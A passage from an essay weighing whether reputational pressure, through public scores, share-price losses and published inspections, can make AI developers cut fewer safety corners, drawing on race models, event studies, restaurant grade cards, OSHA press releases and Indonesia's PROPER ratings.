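Some of these researchers had been modelling AI races for years before they added the media. In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues analysed a race in which companies could advance safely or move faster by ignoring precautions. When the race was short, companies that ignored safety tended to win, but regulation was useful only under some conditions, because what suited individual companies wasn't always bad for society. In a later model by Han's group, too much regulation could prevent people from adopting valuable technology.

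*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of a similar race on people, run between June 2024 and July 2025. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company competing against one anonymous rival. In every round, a safe move advanced the player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 and paid slightly more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

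A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups. They expected the higher risk to make people more careful, but detected no difference. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices.

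The scoring may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe every time ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright. Even in the 90% group, which had the highest maximum risk, that player has only a 10% risk of losing everything and can expect to earn about 99 points on average. Because taking a small risk raised expected points so much, the result doesn't show that people in a race ignore danger.

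The most interesting findings came from unplanned comparisons. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so. In one model, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But some of this could reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. In a model that allowed for such differences between pairs, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the closest comparable model and was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

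The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind chose more unsafe moves, but this was statistically significant only when the researchers also took first-round choices into account (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han may be right that fear of falling behind encourages unsafe development, but their data better support the claim that people copy their rivals.

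Copying could make a public score counterproductive. The players had no customers or suppliers, and only their rivals could see what they did. In a real market, a developer's published conduct would be visible to both its rivals and its trading partners. If a score showed that one company had cut its testing, rivals might cut theirs before any customer had left.

Secrecy could be worse, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. A company that can't check whether its rival is being careful may assume that it isn't. Visibility probably helps most when companies start out careful, since copying then preserves good conduct. Fernández Domingos and Han's own model of their game is consistent with this. The most successful strategy was to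 start safe and then copy the rival when the maximum risk was 90%, but to start unsafe and then copy when it was 60%. Two players who both use the second strategy stay unsafe for the whole race.

### When more competition means less safety

The experiment always had two players, so it can't show whether more competitors would make things worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses this question with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety.

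When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. One plausible reason is that a firm's own safety work matters only if that firm wins, which happens half the time with two equal firms and a tenth of the time with ten. But money spent on speed improves a firm's chances of winning however many rivals it has.

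Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a certain number, building AGI is worthwhile for them, and UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may make the race safer because developers can do more safety work. Above that number, the effect reverses.

This complicates the case for sanctions. When there are few developers, a reputational penalty that makes capital or chips scarcer for all of them could reduce their safety work along with their speed. A sanction that forced the most reckless developer out of the race would be more promising, since it would also leave fewer competitors.

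Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing to move more slowly if its rivals believe the commitment, because they respond by slowing down too. This suggests that a careful company doesn't necessarily lose the race to its competitors. A score could help by making broken commitments visible and damaging to the firm.

### Whether customers who value safety change the result

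Competition has a different effect when companies decide whether to release a product now or test it first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, model two firms making this choice over two periods. A firm that releases in the first period finds out whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but if its rival's product proves safe, the rival keeps more than half of the market.

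Take two firms whose products each have an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. Serving the whole market with a safe product earns $100 million per period, and an unsafe one costs $1 billion in damages. Testing reveals every fault. Releasing untested therefore loses

0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $1 billion = −$10 million

on average in the first period, and waiting would be better for both firms together. If both release at once, they share the market and each loses $5 million. But going first also wins customers. There is an 81% chance that both products are safe, and in that case a first mover that keeps 80% of the market earns $30 million more in the second period than it would from an equal split. That is worth $24.3 million on average.

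| Share kept by the first mover | Expected gain in the second period | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $24.3 million | Both release untested |
| 60% | $8.1 million | Both release or both wait, depending on what each expects |
| 55% | $4.1 million | Both wait and test |

In the middle case, a company that releases while its rival waits would lose $10 million, more than the $8.1 million at stake. If the rival releases, following it costs only $5 million and protects the same $8.1 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". A credible signal that the rival will wait could prevent the race at almost no cost.

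When the first mover keeps 80% of the market, a signal isn't enough to make the firms wait, but a reputational penalty could be. Each firm gains $19.3 million by releasing if its rival also releases, and $14.3 million if the rival waits. If an untested release cost a firm more than $19.3 million in lost business on average, both would do better to wait. That is modest compared with the $100 million market, but customers would need to know that the product was untested and care.

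Customers who judge safety by a product's record in the market could make the race worse. Choi and colleagues point out that the first mover's larger market share can also represent a premium for safety. By the second period, an early product that is still on sale has proved safe in use, while a newcomer's product has usually passed only imperfect tests, so cautious customers might sensibly prefer the older one. But the bigger this premium, the more a firm gains by going first, so these customers also encourage companies to release products before they have finished testing them.

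A reputational market could avoid this if its forecasts accounted for missing tests before the release. A score that rose mainly because a product had been on sale for a year without an accident would have the same problem as the customers' judgments.

Competition can also make firms wait too long to release a product. If the two products share most of their faults and private tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let the other test its product on the public and learn from the result. Even a careful industry sometimes benefits from a cautious early release, and a score that penalized every early release equally would discourage those too.

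Choi and colleagues model only the timing of a release and leave investment in safety to future research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers a reason for optimism about such investment: safety is often hard to separate from quality. Businesses don't want an AI system that invents facts or deletes files, so fierce competition should lead developers to prevent many kinds of accident. But the paper also argues that AI companies are neglecting research into rare catastrophes. An individual customer gains little from that research, and a developer that skips it can sell an excellent product for years before anyone notices.

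## What share prices show about the cost of misconduct

A company that neglects safety loses business only if other people find out. When they do, economists can use its share price to estimate *L*, the future profit that the company loses as a result. They have done this since the 1980s for product recalls, air crashes, fraud and pollution. The results are a problem for a reputational market because, although companies that harm their customers or investors often lose far more than the legal penalty, companies that harm anyone else seem to lose little beyond it.

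### From a fall in price to a reputational penalty

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so news that will drive customers away should lower its price as soon as investors hear it. An event study estimates how much of a price change comes from the news. Researchers work out how the company's shares normally move with the market, usually from about a year of daily prices, and predict what the shares would have done without the news. The difference between the actual return and the predicted return is the abnormal return. Researchers then calculate the reputational penalty by subtracting fines, damages and the cost of repair from the abnormal loss.

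Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in step with the market. A regulator announces that the company sold faulty products. Over the next three days the market rises 1% and the company's shares fall 3%, so the abnormal return is −4%, a loss of $400 million. The company pays a $50 million fine, $80 million in compensation and $20 million for repairs. The remaining $250 million is the reputational penalty.

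This happens to equal what developers A and B each gained by cutting safety work, but it would not have stopped them. A company with a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to lose only $50 million from reputational damage, or $80 million including the fine, compensation and repairs.

The remainder also includes any cost that the researchers failed to subtract, such as further lawsuits that investors might expect or the profits lost if the company has to give up an illegal line of business. But if the news leaked a month earlier, part of the fall has already happened and the estimate is too low.

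AI companies pose an extra problem because news about one often moves the shares of others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chip maker Intel raising the share price of its rival AMD. Measured against an index that includes AMD, Intel's abnormal loss would look bigger than it was. If an accident scared investors away from the whole AI industry, the responsible company's abnormal loss would look smaller than it was, because the index would fall too.

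### Forty British cases

In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out in stages, sometimes over several years, as the regulator investigates, charges and fines the company and shareholders then sue. In Britain, for most of the 2000s, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing until they had finished investigating and set the penalty. Shareholders rarely sued, so investors learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day.

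Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this to get a cleaner measurement. Of all 341 enforcement cases between January 2001 and January 2011, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 because the news had leaked early, seven because the regulator had not said how much compensation the company would pay, and eight because the company had changed owners or other news broke at the same time. That left 40 cases, 29 of them at financial companies.

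In 26 of these, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or by telling shareholders important news too late. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, typically through weak checks against money laundering or by failing to report trades. The averages, as a percentage of the company's value, were:

| Who was harmed | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational penalty |
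|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.31 |
| Third parties | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | none (−0.43) |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

The best-known result is that companies lost nearly nine times as much in reputation as they paid in fines, not counting compensation. In their conclusion, Armour and colleagues apply this figure to fines and compensation together, but their own averages give a multiple of about five for the two combined. Including compensation can matter a lot in a single case. Abbey Life, for example, paid a fine of £1 million in 2002 for mis-selling mortgage products, and £140 million in compensation.

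A loss of nine times the fine is also smaller than it sounds, because British fines were tiny. In half of the cases, fines and compensation together came to no more than about 0.01% of the company's value.

The difference between the two groups matters more here. Companies that harmed third parties had no detectable losses, and lenient fines can't explain this because their fines were larger on average. The regulator fined Bank of Scotland £750,000 in 2003 for mishandling customers' savings, and £1.25 million the following year for breaking money-laundering rules. On average, shareholders lost more in cases like the first.

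Fourteen cases is a small sample, though. The margin of error on the third-party figure is about two percentage points either way, so that figure alone can't rule out a moderate loss. The stronger evidence is that the gap between the groups was statistically significant, and that the third-party average stayed close to zero when Armour and colleagues restored most of the cases they had dropped, which raised the number of third-party cases to 23. The average fall after harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% in that larger, messier sample.

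They also checked whether the losses were really just the profits that companies gave up when they stopped misbehaving. If so, misconduct that clearly made money, such as misleading advertising, should have led to larger losses than misconduct that didn't, such as failing to protect customers' data. They found no such difference, although with only 26 cases they could easily have missed one.

### Fraud and pollution

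Accounting fraud is a useful comparison because its main victims are the company's own investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American regulators pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large, which would be about $176 million.

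Here the researchers also had to subtract the value that false accounts had added to the share price. If false accounts make a company look $100 million more valuable than it is, that $100 million disappears when the truth comes out, even if everyone still trusts the company. On average, each dollar of false value cost a company that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation.

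Pollution mostly harms people who live near a factory, few of whom buy from it. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the fines were known for 148 of them.

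Polluters that faced larger legal penalties also had larger losses, whereas in the British cases larger payments did not go with a larger reputational penalty. Shareholders seem to respond to the expected legal penalty when a company pollutes, and to the risk of losing customers when a bank cheats them.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with the original data and then with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically indistinguishable from zero, although attitudes to pollution have changed since 2000.

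Philipp Krüger found in 2015, however, that investors respond strongly to bad news about companies' social and environmental conduct, including conduct that affects strangers. The response was stronger when the news had clearer legal or economic consequences, which fits the idea that shareholders are estimating what the conduct will cost the company. The size of the penalty for harming trading partners is also in some doubt. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits. Armour and colleagues think this may be because the sample includes less serious cases.

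The most dramatic apparent exception is BP, whose shares lost more than half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and polluting the Gulf of Mexico. Few of the people whose beaches and fisheries the spill ruined had any power over BP as customers. But nobody knew that summer how large the legal bill would be, and it eventually reached around $65 billion. The fall is therefore better evidence that investors fear liability than that BP's trading partners punished it for harming strangers.

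### Why harm to strangers costs so little

Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott argued in 1993 that the reputational penalty for misconduct consists of the changes that customers, lenders and suppliers make to protect themselves. When a bank cheats its customers, other customers have reason to think they will be next, so they leave or stay only for a better deal. Lenders who have read a false set of accounts ask for more interest, and suppliers may want payment in advance. None of them needs to be angry or care about the victims to act this way.

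A company that buys steel from a polluting mill has no commercial reason to change its terms with the mill, because the steel is as good as before and still arrives on time. The people downstream have a reason to, but they don't do business with the mill. They can sue or complain to a regulator, and if they succeed, the cost to the mill is a legal penalty.

This is evidence against the idea that indirect reciprocity already restrains companies. If businesses routinely treated each other according to how they treated outsiders, polluters would lose more than the fine. The studies show how much Rönn's penalty for trading with low scorers would have to change the way companies treat each other, though they don't show that it would fail. A score that only gave people better information about harm to strangers would give most trading partners no new reason to act.

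For AI developers, the pattern suggests that reputation will discourage failures that harm customers much more than failures that harm third parties. A model that deletes a customer's files or leaks the customer's secrets makes other customers worry about their own. But both harms in Irresponsible AI's score, the money that criminals steal with its models and the major attack, fall mainly on third parties.

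The British averages give a rough idea of the difference. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, *L* had to exceed $1.25 billion to deter a developer from a shortcut worth $250 million. If a developer worth $50 billion harmed customers and lost 2.31% of its value, the loss would be about $1.2 billion, which is nearly enough. If it harmed strangers instead, the best estimate of its reputational penalty is zero, so only the law could deter it.

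Figures from British banks are only a rough guide to AI, for two reasons. First, customers might sensibly conclude that a developer whose model helps terrorists is careless about everything else. Poor security, for instance, could expose both the model and its customers' data. Second, the third-party cases in the British sample were mostly failures of paperwork and supervision. An AI system that helped to kill thousands of people would provoke a very different reaction, though judging by what happened to BP, much of it would probably come through courts and legislatures.

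### How investors treat AI failures

There is still little research on share prices and AI incidents. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Inaccurate results caused the largest losses, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness, in that order.

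Unfairness came last, which roughly fits the older pattern. A customer who gets wrong answers can buy from someone else, but an unfair algorithm often rejects people who never chose it, such as job applicants. However, the study covered only service failures, so it provides little evidence about accidents that hurt only outsiders.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% at five American firms, eight times the average fall in the British cases involving customers or investors. With only five firms, a single collapse could account for most of that average. The study also found that financial companies as a group lost 0.13% over three days, which is weak evidence that one firm's AI failure can lower its competitors' share prices too.

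Investors may also react before anything has gone wrong, as a reputational market would need them to. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American companies outside the technology sector around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over two weeks, shares in companies with low ESG scores returned about 4 percentage points less than shares in those with high scores, after accounting for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The difference was concentrated among companies more exposed to AI and depended most on their scores for privacy and data security. The prices of options that pay out in a crash also rose more for companies with poor social scores.

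Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started charging companies for the risk of an AI scandal. The evidence from the first two weeks supports this fairly well. Their explanation of later returns is harder to accept. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought low-scoring companies with high AI exposure and bet against high-scoring ones gained around 55%, which they interpret as compensation for the risk. But if investors mark a share down by 4% to compensate for risk, they should later earn roughly 4% more, not 55%. Most of the gain must have another cause, and shareholders who ignored the poor scores did very well.

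Either way, these investors cared most about companies losing control of data, often their customers' data. Companies' warnings to investors are similarly selective. American law requires listed companies to disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to other people belongs there only if it could cost the company money. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used AI models to sort 9,001 AI incidents and the filings of 328 companies by type of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check filings from before and after the incident.

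In half of those incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before or afterwards. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies that disclose more risks will match more incidents by chance, so to account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues reshuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. Companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society beforehand by chance alone, but they actually disclosed 1%.

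This doesn't prove that such harms cost companies nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what incidents cost them, so some companies may have kept quiet about a real expense. And while filings before 2024 failed to cover 85% of incidents in which AI discriminated against a group or produced toxic content about it, filings since then have missed only 3%. Many of those affected were not customers, so harm to outsiders can become a financial risk. But the researchers can't separate the effect of new laws from that of ChatGPT's release, after which companies began disclosing many kinds of AI risk at once.

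### What happens after the fall

None of the event studies followed companies to see whether they behaved better after their shares fell. A fall makes shareholders poorer, but the managers responsible for the misconduct may already have left, and those who remain may spend more on publicity than on preventing further misconduct.

The filings offer a little evidence on this, and it isn't encouraging. Companies warned of the relevant type of risk both before and after 845 of the incidents. They left the wording unchanged after 45% of these, and changed it without adding anything about the risk after another 44%. But wording is a poor guide to conduct, and some companies did act. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger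 and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press.

Event studies could also underestimate the effect of reputation. They include only companies that misbehaved and got caught, so they leave out companies that behaved well because they feared damage to their reputation. If reputation prevented nearly all misconduct, the studies would measure only the losses of the few companies it failed to deter.

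### Developers without a share price

The method works only for companies with listed shares. Of the 9,001 AI incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the American securities regulator. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But Allmendinger and colleagues, whose filings run to the end of September 2026, had to leave out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private. OpenAI alone had more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. Anthropic still had no public share price in early November, when people were betting on its value at listing.

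Investors set a private company's valuation in funding rounds that are months apart. By the next round, the effect of one scandal is mixed up with the effects of new products, new customers and changes in the rest of the industry.

Listing would not solve this for the biggest developers. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares typically move by 1.5% in a day, its value typically changes by $45 billion. A scandal that cost it $1 billion in future business would lower the share price by about 0.03%, far too little for an event study to detect.

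## Published inspections: restaurants, workplaces and factories

Several governments have measured how businesses behave, published the results and then measured again. These programmes are better evidence than event studies of share prices on whether a public score changes conduct, because repeated inspections can show what a company does after its misconduct becomes known.

### Grades in restaurant windows

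In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers rarely learned the results. An inspector started from 100 points and deducted a fixed number for each fault, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature or 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter.

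Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors came at random times, so for much of 1998 some restaurants had a card while others were still waiting for one. This let Jin and Leslie fairly compare the revenue of restaurants with and without cards.

Before grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, those with an A earned 5.7% more than before, those with a B earned 0.7% more, and those with a C earned 1% less. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so moving from a B to an A meant roughly $13,000 a year in extra revenue. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

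The cards raised *p*, the chance that others notice a shortcut, from close to zero to nearly one. A diner who saw a C could easily eat next door instead. *L*, the restaurant's loss when a shortcut was noticed, was small, but so was the cost of a fridge thermometer or an extra hour of cleaning.

Restaurants had some reason to keep clean even before the hygiene cards. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain encourages good hygiene, and that the share of repeat customers in an area affects the strength of the incentive, much as Klein and Leffler's argument about future sales would predict. But franchisees, who own their restaurant and use the chain's name, tended to rely on other branches to maintain the chain's reputation. Even with these incentives in place, the cards improved hygiene significantly.

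Some cities in Los Angeles County took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to show it. Those with a B or C did about as well as those with an A, so customers apparently didn't assume the worst about a restaurant that hid its grade. In theory they should have, just as traders in a reputational market might treat a company's silence as bad news. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had described the cards as compulsory, so customers took an empty window to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet.

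A missing grade was also hard to interpret in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary grades in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with bad results generally posted less often, but the best A restaurants also posted less often than weaker A restaurants, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves.

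### Whether fewer people fell ill

The most famous result of the 2003 study is that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Jin and Leslie used this as their main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, because higher hygiene scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient.

Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the debates it identified. The three researchers had also believed the result. While planning a trial of restaurant grades near Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why the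 fall had been so visible there.

The likely answer is eggs. In the mid-1990s, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state, and the main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Egg producers then tightened their safety rules, and the outbreak faded just as Los Angeles introduced its cards. Neighbouring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, but its reported salmonella cases followed almost the same course:

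| Cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which the outbreak had not affected. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998, and found an apparent benefit about as large as in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and allowed food poisoning to have its own trend, the effect disappeared.

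In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They also report that the fall is pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of the south, a pattern the outbreak would produce. The same pattern could appear if the cards also improved hygiene in nearby counties, for instance through restaurant chains, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones.

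Ho and colleagues have the stronger case on the 20% figure. The cards may still have affected health, because better methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, as Ho and colleagues point out in a working-paper version of their study. They did not dispute the findings on revenue and scores. The revenue finding is good evidence that customers read the grades and acted on them. The rise in scores is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens now that the hospital figures no longer support it.

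### Inspectors who round up

Before the grade cards, the distribution of restaurant inspection scores in Los Angeles was smooth. Afterwards it had a tall spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some owners may have aimed for 90 and stopped there, but Jin and Leslie think it much more plausible that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short. The point between 89 and 90 had made no difference before the cards, but it was now worth $13,000 a year to the owner accompanying the inspector.

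Ho, in *Fudging the nudge* (2012), found similar problems in other cities. Grades were inflated in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A, and New York's inspectors scored so inconsistently that a good score did little to predict a restaurant's next one. Ho also concluded that grading distorted how New York used its inspectors.

Publishing the exact score would remove the sudden jump in value between 89 and 90, but people who use the score could create a similar jump by setting their own cutoff. If pension funds agreed to avoid every company with a reputational score below zero, a company at −50 would have a strong incentive to gain 50 points however it could, while one at −5,000 might not try.

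How a score is presented can matter as much as what it measures. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, in which showing hygiene scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A warning shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intention to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

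### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

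*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares employers whose penalties fell just above and just below the threshold for publicity. Comparing publicised workplaces with all others would be misleading, because the publicised ones were the worst offenders. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but is far more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers couldn't aim to stay below it, and penalties did not bunch on either side.

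Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation. If the first employer's penalty was just above the threshold, later inspections of its neighbours found 0.45 fewer violations on average. But regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. If press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of each was

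0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Neighbours of employers just below the threshold averaged about 2.4 violations, so this is a 73% fall. Johnson found no such change at made-up thresholds or at workplaces in other industries.

Serious accidents seem to have fallen as well. In areas where a penalty was just above the threshold, OSHA carried out 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital. That figure must be too high. Only about a quarter of those penalties led to an extra press release, so to produce a 47% drop, the releases would have had to prevent more than 100% of accidents. Such accidents are rare, so chance probably exaggerated the effect.

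The best-known number from the study is that one press release prevents as many violations as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* explains where it comes from. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspects about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and finds about 30% fewer violations. An inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. So the press release is worth about

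311 × 30 ÷ 48 ≈ 194 inspections

and the gap between 194 and 210 presumably comes from rounding. The draft counted only neighbours within five kilometres and arrived at a minimum of 40.

Both figures somewhat overstate the effect of press releases relative to inspections, because they include a release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace that OSHA inspected. A press release also needs an inspection to report on, so publicity can increase the effect of inspections but can't replace them.

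Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. Comparing cases just above and just below the $40,000 threshold mostly answers this objection, because those other things should be about the same in both groups. His stronger objection is that an employer with a hundred minor violations might never reach the threshold, so the policy left some careless employers alone. The first Trump administration discontinued the policy.

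### Which readers employers feared

Johnson found that the kinds of violation not described in the press release fell at least as much as those it described. This is evidence against the idea that employers reduced violations because the news reminded them that OSHA exists. If that were the reason, they should mainly have fixed the faults in the press release, since inspectors were evidently looking for those.

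The press releases appear to have worked mainly because workers read them. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at neighbouring workplaces in counties where unions were relatively common, but had no detectable effect where unions were rarer. Johnson found the same pattern when comparing states by whether their laws let workers in unionised workplaces avoid paying union dues, which tends to weaken unions. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect was also larger in places with strong local newspapers.

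The threshold rules out other explanations less well for this comparison than for the main result. Areas with strong unions also differ from other areas in their politics, mix of employers and other ways, any of which could explain part of the difference. But union strength is a plausible explanation, because workers who learn that their factory is dangerous can demand repairs, ask for higher pay or leave, and they do this more effectively when they can bargain together.

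Business customers sometimes acted too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release reported widespread safety violations. For Rönn's chain of sanctions to work, many more buyers would have to drop suppliers for endangering other people, as Starbucks did. The Starbucks case is a single anecdote, however, and a flavouring supplier is probably easy to replace.

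### Colours for Indonesian factories

Pollution is a harder test of published inspections, because most of the people it harms are neither customers nor staff. In the early 1990s, Indonesia had pollution standards but hardly enforced them. In June 1995, its environmental agency launched the Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating (PROPER). According to World Bank (1996), whose researchers helped to build the system, the agency gathered data on 187 factories and weighted each pollutant by how dangerous it was. It combined the results into one score per factory, then converted each score into one of five colours. Gold meant excellent, green very good and blue adequate. Red factories broke the standards, and black ones were the worst polluters.

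The agency first named only the five factories that had earned green; none had earned gold. It told the red and black factories their ratings privately and gave them six months, until December, to improve before it published the remaining ratings.

The share of pilot factories that met the standards had risen from 35% to 51% by March 1997, according to *Indonesia's program for pollution control, evaluation, and rating (PROPER)*. If the pilot group was all 187 factories, that is about 30 more factories in compliance. García, Afsah and Sterner acknowledge in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* that critics say something else might have caused the fall in pollution.

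The same three researchers still found a clear effect when they used a control group of factories. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2009) estimates that the programme cut two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32%. Factories responded immediately and kept improving over the following months. Those with poor records responded most, as the dirtier companies did when KLD first rated them. One weakness is that the study measured milligrams of pollution per litre of waste water, a figure that a factory can lower by adding clean water without releasing less pollution.

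*Which Firms are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Schemes for Pollution Control* (2009) describes publicity as the only source of incentives in PROPER, which had no fines or rewards of its own. It finds that foreign-owned factories responded more strongly than private domestic ones. This would make sense if the publicity worked mainly by influencing parent companies and buyers abroad.

Drawing on a survey of factory managers, Shakeb Afsah, Allen Blackman and Damayanti Ratunanda reported in 2000 that an important benefit of PROPER was telling managers how much their own factories polluted and how to reduce that pollution. If so, part of the 32% had nothing to do with reputation, and the agency might have achieved that part by informing the factories privately.

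The programme collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, and Indonesia was reviving it by 2004, according to an earlier version of the water-pollution study. Scores that depend on public inspectors need continued funding. The programme is now compulsory for companies including those that are listed or make goods for export, and its ratings draw on site visits and companies' own documents (Lekslawyer).

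### An inventory that companies fill in themselves

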